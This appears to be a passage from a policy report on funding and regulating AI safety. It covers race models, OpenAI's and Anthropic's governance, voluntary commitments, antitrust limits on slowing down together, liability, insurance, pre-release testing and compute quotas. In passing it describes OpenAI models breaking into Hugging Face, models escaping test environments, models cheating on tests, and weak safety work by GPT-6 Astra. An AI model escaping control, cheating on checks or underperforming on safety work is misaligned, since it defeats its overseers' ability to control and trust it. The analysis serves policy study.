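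In Gan's scenario, the benefit of extra safety work depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Devoting a steady 14.5% of computing to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58% in the baseline, a gain of 17 percentage points. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the same rule cuts the chance from 97.9% to 96.8%, a gain of about one point. The starting chance is higher in this case because the danger is the same but the ordinary 5% of safety work protects less.

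The uncertainty that most weakens Gan's fixed rules is whether safety work also speeds up capability research. If it does, safety computing delays progress less than expected, and a regulator could require more of it. Gan finds that knowing this in advance would be worth as much as cutting catastrophe risk by up to about six percentage points, while knowing how productive safety research is would hardly change the best rule. But Gan's regulator has already decided how much service customers will give up. For someone still choosing the size of the budget, the productivity of safety research is the more important unknown.

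A funder could reduce some of the uncertainty cheaply. It could pay several teams to develop ways to catch models cheating, then have an independent group test these methods on models it has deliberately trained to cheat. The results would show which teams deserve more money, though not how much their methods lower the risk of extinction.

### After a tenfold cut

A sceptic may think that the assumed risk is ten times too high, or that the money would achieve only a tenth as much as assumed. In Jones's main model, by the paper's own arithmetic, spending falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective. Growiec and Prettner's planner gives up 25% of consumption in the case with 30% growth. The planner would give up about 3% if both risks were ten times smaller, and about the same if the payment removed only a tenth of them.

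In Jones's simpler formula, the budget shrinks in proportion and never reaches zero. The formula assumes the first dollars are the most useful, which is plausible for a young field.

| Assumed risk | Fall in the risk when spending rises by 1% | Best US budget per year, over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | $34 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | $3.4 billion |
| 1% | 0.001% | $3.4 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | $340 million |

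None of these budgets is close to 1% of GDP. They are based only on American lives, though, and exclude future generations. Valuing each life in the rest of the world at even a tenth of the American figure would more than triple each budget.

Gan's advice to do safety research early still holds if the total risk is lower, because the best timing depends on how the risk is spread over time, not on its total. The advice is less certain if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve, because the same amount of computing would then produce more knowledge later.

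Current spending is small compared with the $34 billion in the first row, but not compared with the $340 million in the last row. Anthropic alone probably used about $340 million of computing for safety in the first half of 2026. Someone who makes both cuts can therefore reasonably believe that companies already spend enough. With only one cut, judging whether they do would require a breakdown of safety spending by type of harm, which no company publishes.

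## Whether companies can hold themselves back

If developers neglect safety partly because they fear losing to rivals, they could try to solve the problem themselves before governments step in. A company can write limits into its legal structure, publish promises it would be embarrassed to break, or agree to slow down if its rivals slow down too. Developers have relied on legal structures and promises for years, and in 2026 they began to argue in public about slowing down together.

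### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Computing cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. The non-profit's board kept control of the subsidiary, and the board's directors owed their duty to the mission.

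In November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors never said they had acted over a dangerous product, so we don't know how they would have handled one. But legal control gave the board little power once staff and investors could take most of the company's value elsewhere.

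In October 2025, after long talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and dropped the cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission, whereas the ordinary rule for public benefit corporations lets directors balance the mission against shareholders' profits. However, the two boards had mostly the same members when the arrangement began, so few of the foundation's directors could judge the company from outside.

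Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the public benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for balancing these badly, so someone harmed by a model cannot sue on that ground. In a listed company, shareholders need shares worth about $2 million to bring such a suit.

Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's directors and may not directly own its stock. According to the company's October 2026 prospectus, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost every other question. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

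Public shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to hurry, even when a six-week delay might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But the founders could use the same votes to go faster, and the company can amend the trust's powers. Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes at Meta, and he uses that freedom to oppose an industry slowdown. Founder control makes a company careful only if its founders are, and it has no effect on their rivals.

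### Promises and how companies kept them

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including testing models before release and protecting their weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Others joined later, and in 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched the commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average score for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores depend on what companies disclose, so a company with good security would also score zero if it disclosed nothing about it.

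At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Most published a framework, though xAI produced only a draft by the agreed date and finished it six months later.

These frameworks have changed what companies do. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices make biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards its policy required. Days earlier, it had narrowed the policy's security standard so that the company no longer had to protect the model from its most sophisticated insiders.

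A company also decides for itself whether it has crossed a limit it set. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it agreed. OpenAI did pause some training, but outsiders could not tell whether the framework was the reason.

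Competition has also loosened companies' safety promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any change and first check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were already in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

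Clauses like OpenAI's weaken a promise more as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of keeping its safeguards under pressure. With two developers, each has a 20% chance of seeing its rival drop them. With five, the chance that at least one of a developer's four rivals drops them is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), so each developer would be more likely than not to be allowed to drop its own.

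The clause makes sense for some dangers. If criminals can already get the same help from a careless competitor, one company's filter protects few people and loses it customers. The clause makes less sense for AI models that break out of their test environments, because a company's own escapes are just as harmful when its rivals are careless. In the race models, a commitment is also valuable because rivals can count on it, and an escape clause removes that assurance.

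### The July statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, and asked the US government to support international work on ways "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

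The more than 1,200 people who signed the statement, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. According to a count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the early signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Staff of xAI were conspicuously absent.

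Most employees did not sign the statement, and those who did are not a representative sample of their colleagues. But the signatories included several people who direct the research, and their account of the pressure that the race models assume is better evidence of a race than large budgets are.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's reply to them: "It is their company. They could just stop." He is right that no law stops a company from slowing down alone. In Gan's race model, though, if one of three developers slows down alone, that removes only about a quarter of the risk that a rule binding all three would remove.

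Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. But stronger wording would probably have attracted fewer senior signatories.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, turned the general request into a plan for pacing. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the plan's three steps.

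- **Evaluators inside companies.** Independent organisations such as METR would get the kind of access that employees have, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks.
- **Agreement among developers in democratic countries.** A model that could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain rate would, for example, have to pass agreed alignment tests before its developer went further. Developers might also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they use AI to improve AI.
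- **Agreement with other governments, including China.** This would need inspections, and Amodei called it the hardest part.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and offered them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman promised the same within a day. One company's public commitment had quickly produced another, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict. But admitting evaluators barely slows a company, and neither promise limited how fast the company making it would move.

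Amodei does not expect voluntary restraint by companies to be enough. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he wrote that the most effective method is "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", because it covers those unwilling to cooperate.

Altman supported the aim but said companies could start without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He would also welcome consistent federal safety requirements. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body that would design tests and work with federal agencies.

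Others rejected the slowdown. Jensen Huang, who had already said that market forces were enough, advised the industry to "run as fast as you can", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Zuckerberg, who also trusts market incentives, noted that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. The delay supports his view, but only for harm to a company's own users. When an agent that acts for its users goes wrong, it does most of its damage to them, so Meta had a commercial reason to wait.

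President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and rejected calls for new rules. Amodei's plan depends on the US government to bind unwilling companies and negotiate with other countries, so Trump's refusal blocks much of it. His administration had nonetheless intervened in particular cases. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Companies thus faced unpredictable restrictions but had no common rule that would have slowed their rivals equally.

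### What antitrust law allows

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

A safety motive is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society had argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held, in effect, that Congress had chosen competition and the engineers could not decide for themselves that it was unsafe.

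The danger for AI companies therefore depends on what they agree. The analyses by Holland & Knight and in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggest roughly this order:

| What rivals might do together | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about attacks, misuse or flaws in models | Low, since US agencies approved similar sharing of cyber threats in 2014 |
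| Pay for joint safety research while each sets its own schedule | Fairly low |
| Write common safety tests | Depends on whether the tests shut out smaller rivals |
| Agree when to release models | High |
| Agree to limit training or slow development | Highest, and possibly illegal whatever the motive |

Much useful safety work sits near the top of the table. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. That fear has not stopped all cooperation. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk. The law is a serious obstacle mainly to agreements about speed, which have the strongest support from race models.

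Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice. He said that companies seeking both new regulation and an exemption set off "all of my alarm bells", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Department of Justice's antitrust division, was more receptive and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern.

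Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, a few days after the essay. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's call, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding the matter among themselves, not to the companies asking the government for rules or for an exemption.

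The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. Posts of approval on the same day are weak evidence of one, since companies may make similar decisions independently. The case was still pending in November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Even a weak claim can make lawyers cautious, because successful antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their losses. If a court found that a slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each, the companies would owe $1.8 billion for each year of it after tripling.

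Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. Another called for regulation in advance instead of an exemption or self-restraint, arguing that developers had already shown their incentives.

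Guidance tells companies what the agencies will do, and courts may find it persuasive, but it does not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing. Only Congress could do that, and few of the answers address this gap. Guidance could be enough for companies that want to share warnings. Companies that want to limit training together would need an exemption or, more simply, a law that imposed the limit on all of them, because obeying a law involves no agreement with competitors.

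The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on a replacement in July 2026. A US waiver would not settle the matter in Europe, where, as Constantin notes, the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

### Whether other countries would carry on

After the July statement, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" This is the most common objection to a slowdown, and the signatories partly concede it by saying that no country will slow down alone.

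How long the leading companies could hold back depends on the size of their lead. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by about four months. If the American leaders all halved their speed while everyone else continued as before, the gap would shrink by half a month every month, and the lead would be gone in about eight months. Safety researchers would have those eight months to deal with four months' worth of new capabilities. The lead might last longer, because developers who learn from the leaders' models would have less to copy. By this estimate, though, a slowdown without China would still be short.

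Amodei wants to lengthen the lead with chip export controls, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). With a lead of eight months, the same slowdown could last 16 months. But China may see a plan to slow down and pull further ahead as a way to win. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

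*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, tests Amodei's plan against a two-player race model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The players' choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, how bad losing control of AI would be and how sure they are that the prize exists. Both may pause, both may race, or both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. The article interprets the plan as assuming a fourth case, in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting because it fears a catastrophe more, not because it has fewer chips. On that view, sharing evidence about incidents with Beijing could do more to bring about an agreement than further export controls. If no agreement is possible, chip controls could still be useful because they give the leader more time.

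Supporters of a deal reply that countries can verify agreements even when they distrust each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. The precedent is encouraging but limited. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but not underground tests, which they could not. Later treaties capped missiles, which satellites could count. Outside observers cannot measure how fast AI is improving itself, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions.

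Even inside a company, measuring progress is hard. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. Limits on inputs are easier to check. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and compare computing logs with electricity use, though a country might hide some sites, and better algorithms would let a developer do more with the same chips. A first agreement modeled on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty would cover only very large training runs at declared sites and leave out whatever inspectors could not see. It would be weaker than a full limit on the pace of AI progress, but each side would have more reason to believe that the other was keeping it.

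Agreements within the United States would not need foreign inspectors. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the checking and gain experience with methods that a later treaty would need.

### Concern or self-interest

Sceptics think the calls to slow down serve the companies that make them. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Huang suggested that developers exaggerate security problems because they are about to sell security products. David Sacks, an investor and frequent critic of Amodei, said companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence and should not demand their preferred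 regulation in return.

Sincere concern and self-interest can often explain the same behavior. Anthropic's high share of signatories could reflect either, since a leading company gains most from freezing the race and a company founded over safety worries attracts staff who share them. The signature of Meta's chief scientist is more informative because he gained nothing obvious by signing. On the same day, the head of Meta attacked rival developers for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

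What the proposed rules would cost different companies also helps in judging Anthropic's sincerity. A paperwork requirement that costs $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. A limit on the largest training runs would cost Anthropic a great deal and the start-up nothing. Amodei's plan includes limits on large training runs, which is evidence for sincerity. It also includes chip controls and the crackdown on distillation, which would mostly hurt his competitors. If Congress wrote a bill with the restrictions on rivals but without the limits on training runs, Anthropic's reaction would be strong evidence of its motives.

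The choice of evaluators could also help show which of the two readings is right. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and that METR has received money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Neither fact proves bias, but an evaluator has a reason to be lenient when the company it evaluates is paying it $1 billion. Officials should look for reports that embarrass the company and check whether the company keeps the evaluators who wrote them.

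Since the essay, Anthropic has released Opus 5.5 quickly, which supports the sceptics, and postponed its next training run, which supports its defenders if the delay was real. Evaluators who work on site and have the right to publish could tell outsiders whether it was.

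## Choosing what governments should pay for, require or do

Companies can restrain themselves for a while, but restraint breaks down when rivals refuse to join or the law forbids an agreement. A government that wants more safety than voluntary restraint produces can choose from many policies, each of which corrects only some market failures. For example, a lawsuit won't fund research that nobody will pay for, and a grant for that research won't slow a race between companies. Officials should therefore identify the failure they want to correct before choosing a policy.

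| Instrument | Fault it corrects best | Where it does little | First sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits for damage | Harm to outsiders that a court can trace | Shared knowledge; harm larger than the company is worth | Developers move risky work into subsidiaries with few assets |
| Tax on risk | Harm to outsiders, including very large harm | Shared knowledge | Developers rename the taxed work and carry on |
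| Compulsory insurance | Small developers that could not pay for an accident; managers who ignore rare ones | Harm above the policy limit; exploratory research | Careful and careless developers pay the same premium |
| Tests before release, with power to block | Dangers that buyers cannot see | Accidents inside the company | Testers get only days, or officials block models for reasons the law does not list |
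| Minimum share of computing for safety | Racing at the expense of safety | Poor-quality research | Rivals use the published "safety" results mainly to build stronger models |
| Grants and free computing | Shared knowledge | Racing | Companies cut their own spending on the same subject |
| Prizes and promises to buy | Shared knowledge, when the goal is clear | Research with no obvious finish line | The winning entry works only on the contest's own test |
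| Government testing body | Dangers that buyers cannot see | Racing, unless someone acts on the results | Experienced testers leave faster than the body can replace them |
| Public AI project | Racing, if rivals believe it puts safety first | Abuse of power by those who run it | The project sets its deadlines by a rival's progress |

### A method that five developers need and none will fund

Suppose a method for catching models that cheat on their tests would cost $50 million to develop. It would be worth $20 million to each of five developers, mostly because they would have fewer accidents. The total benefit would be $100 million, so the work is worth doing, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $30 million.

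The developers might solve this themselves. If all five share the cost, each pays $10 million for a method worth $20 million to it. Three would be enough, at about $17 million each, but two would not, because each would have to pay $25 million. Every developer would therefore prefer to be one of the two that stay out and get the method free, so they may all wait a long time for others to pay.

An outside firm could also develop the method and license it to the five for $12 million each, or $60 million in total. This works if the firm can keep the software's details secret, but not if anyone who understands the idea can rebuild the method in a week.

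If neither happens, a government could pay in three ways:

- It could give a research team the full $50 million and publish the result. This is simple, but taxpayers then pay for a gift worth $100 million to five rich companies.
- It could pay one developer slightly more than $30 million, on condition that the developer publishes. The developer would cover the remaining cost because the method is worth $20 million to it. Officials would need to know that figure, though, and every developer has a reason to understate it.
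- It could charge each developer $10 million. Taxpayers pay nothing and each developer still comes out $10 million ahead, unless one of them would gain less than the others. A developer that gained only $5 million would lose $5 million.

The method might also fail. With a 40% chance of success, the developers' expected gain is only $40 million, less than the cost. The project would then be worthwhile only if success also spared outsiders more than $25 million of harm. A government can limit its losses by paying for a $5 million trial first and asking the developers to test the result on their own models. If none of them does, the $20 million figure was probably exaggerated.

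### Making companies bear the cost

Liability is attractive because officials don't need to know which precautions work. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced a bill to classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue developers for harm, including psychological harm, caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that developers would spend time and money on caution instead of on staying ahead.

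Liability gives developers little extra reason to fund research that their competitors can also use. If stricter courts doubled the value of the cheating detector to $40 million for each developer, none would pay its $50 million cost alone. Two developers could split the cost, so cooperation would be easier, but the other three would still get the method for free.

A company held liable also can't pay more than it owns. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds fail too, because nobody can pay for a catastrophe for humanity afterwards. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy, in which courts add punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been far worse. But if one such accident in 1,000 turned into a $10 trillion disaster, courts would have to add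 $10 billion in damages for each small one, which few judges would do.

A tax can address these harms because the government collects it before the disaster. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion would not spend $20 billion to halve a 1% risk of a $10 trillion disaster. A tax equal to the expected harm would be $100 billion, or $50 billion if the company took the precaution, so the company would now spend the $20 billion to save $50 billion. But someone has to measure the risk to set this tax. A flat tax on computing power is much easier to collect, but it charges careful and careless companies the same amount, so it slows both without rewarding the precaution.

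Insurance gives the job of measuring risk to a company that loses money if it gets the answer wrong. An insurer can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. But insurance also weakens customers' own reason to be careful, because someone else pays for accidents. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance makes industries safer only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have priced risks too low to win customers or helped clients comply only on paper.

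Trout expects insurance to do the most to prevent rare, catastrophic accidents that hurt people who are not customers, because customers already push companies to avoid ordinary accidents. Managers often hold a post for only a few years, so they may never see a rare accident. But if a $50 billion accident had a 1% chance of happening each year, the premium would be at least $500 million a year, and a precaution that halved the risk would save $250 million at the next renewal.

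Compulsory insurance would affect small developers more. A developer worth $2 billion that runs the same risk can expect to lose only $20 million, 1% of what it owns. If it had to buy full cover, it would face the whole $500 million and would have to become much safer or leave the business. The largest developers could pay for such an accident themselves, so for them most of the benefit would come from the inspections.

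Existing insurance policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so almost nobody is insured against an AI catastrophe. Trout wants the law to require the few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes alone, through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. He would bar each developer from setting up its own insurer instead. A mutual that covered all five developers in the example would pay for the cheating detector, because its owners would receive all the savings.

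Even a mutual insurer would pay for too little exploratory research. It gains from research that reduces the claims it expects to pay, but it saves nothing by preventing harm above its policy limits. It also has no past claims from dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Research on those dangers needs a funder that does not have to recover its money from premiums.

### Requiring tests before release

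Tests before release suit dangers that buyers cannot see. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a system modelled on aviation. Qualified outsiders, either a public agency or private testers licensed by the government, would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

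The draft bill Anthropic has since shown to lawmakers is much narrower. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill omits automated research, the fourth danger on Amodei's list. Only the Commerce Department could request a halt, which a federal judge in Washington would have to order.

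This nearly reverses the aviation model. An aircraft maker has to show that its plane is safe before it carries passengers. Under the draft, the government would have to show that a model was about to do great harm. The reported terms don't say how probable the harm must be, so a judge would have to decide that quickly. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified, since no known estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion.

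A high threshold does protect companies from officials who might block a model for political reasons, and recent experience makes that a reasonable concern. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) says the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. A company in that position might well prefer a judge and a written list of dangers. But a government could provide both with a lower threshold.

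The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest, and Anthropic's contract with Accenture raises the same worry. The government could remove much of the problem by collecting the fees itself and assigning an evaluator to each developer.

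Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House this summer. That bill would let the government halt dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

A power to block releases also needs a penalty large enough to deter companies from ignoring it. In 2025 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test and approve advanced models, with a fine of $1 million a day for releasing one without going through the process. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as Reason reported. But Anthropic took in more than $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it could have paid the fine with about half a per cent of its revenue.

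The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in every quarter of a year, 3% would be about $2 billion, an amount the American fine would take five and a half years to reach.

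Providers assess their own models and can release them without the Commission's approval, though the Commission can check them later. This avoids delays, but a dangerous model could be on sale for months before anyone in government looks at it. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. An unreleased model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so the Act, the law with the largest fines, may not cover the year's best-known accident.

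CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest AI bills in American states failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. Such laws change little at careful companies, but they stop those companies from quietly dropping the practice. ARI would go further and hold every developer's published safety framework to minimum federal standards, so that a company could no longer meet its obligations by writing a weak one.

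### Requiring a share of computing power for safety

Requiring every developer to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety reduces the pressure to race, because no developer falls behind its competitors by complying. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a minimum of about 5%, rising to about 25% once the rules work. Companies would also have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave at most about 5% for capability research once the safety minimum reaches 25%.

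The safety minimum would hardly affect Anthropic at first, since safety research already uses perhaps 4.4% of its total computing power. Reaching 25% would take nearly six times as much, and a company without enough good projects might fill the quota with bad ones. The proposal therefore allows companies to donate computing power to outside safety non-profits.

A fixed percentage also leaves officials little room for favouritism, since the same number applies to every company. In the long run, the AI Futures Project prefers a rule under which independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a limit, such as an average of 1% a month. This would reward any precaution that worked, including ones that no rule had anticipated. But it would leave more room for favouritism, because a hostile government could pressure the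 assessors. Companies would also press them to find that their models were safe. A 1% monthly limit would also be extremely loose compared with American aviation rules, which allow a chance of about one in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### Checking that safety computing is safety work

Any required minimum of computing for safety gives companies a reason to relabel capability research as safety work. To avoid arguments over definitions, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish all the results, and nearly all the code, from work done with that computing.

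Suppose a company uses $10 million of its safety computing to develop a training technique that would be worth $30 million as a secret. If it has to publish the technique, its rivals can use it without paying to develop it, and most of the advantage disappears. The company would then do better to spend the quota on real safety work. An auditor only has to check that the company published the results, which is much easier than judging what the research was for.

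Publication may, however, lead safety researchers to avoid experiments on the company's newest systems, because the published code would reveal how those systems work. Older models, which they could study instead, may not have the same faults. The proposal would let outside auditors approve some secrecy case by case, as long as they made the company publish any gains in capability. The auditors would again have to judge what counts as a gain.

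An auditor who cannot rely on publication can still check the labels. After confirming that the company's computing logs include every large job, the auditor can read the code and results of a random sample of jobs, with larger jobs more likely to be picked. If 10% of the safety computing is mislabelled, a sample of 50 will include at least one mislabelled job 99.5% of the time. Even an auditor who recognises only half of them will catch at least one 92% of the time. Confidential interviews with researchers would help find those the auditor misses. The auditor can also check six months later who used the results. If the people training the next model used them and the safety researchers did not, the label was probably wrong.

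This kind of audit requires far more access than evaluators have usually had. In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator at METR describes the limits on its recent report on several companies. METR had to justify each question in advance, lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact what they liked. The evaluator's friend compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. The evaluator would prefer companies to open all their AI research to outsiders, which would make it easy to check compliance with almost any rule, but admits that this would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China.

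Even a perfect audit of the labels would not reveal poor work like GPT-6 Astra's on safety tasks, so funders and regulators also need someone to test the results.

### Paying for research and for results

Grants suit research that is useful to everyone but can't be sold. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Policy Is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* argued in March 2025 that governments should fund alignment work where politics blocks regulation. Governments can award grants without going to court or needing AI companies to cooperate.

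Britain already does this through the Alignment Project, which offers researchers up to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The other funders include Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, and companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that also supports the fund, says Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million of computing credits for experiments that universities could not normally afford. Company money adds to the public budget, but public funders should make sure the companies don't steer funding away from research into faults in their own products.

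A government can also subsidise safety teams inside the companies, where the strongest models are. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests that CAISI could pay for computing power for alignment teams. But public money could replace private money. If a government gives a company's safety team $20 million and the company moves $15 million of its own to product work, safety spending rises by only $5 million. The contract should therefore require the company to maintain its own safety spending.

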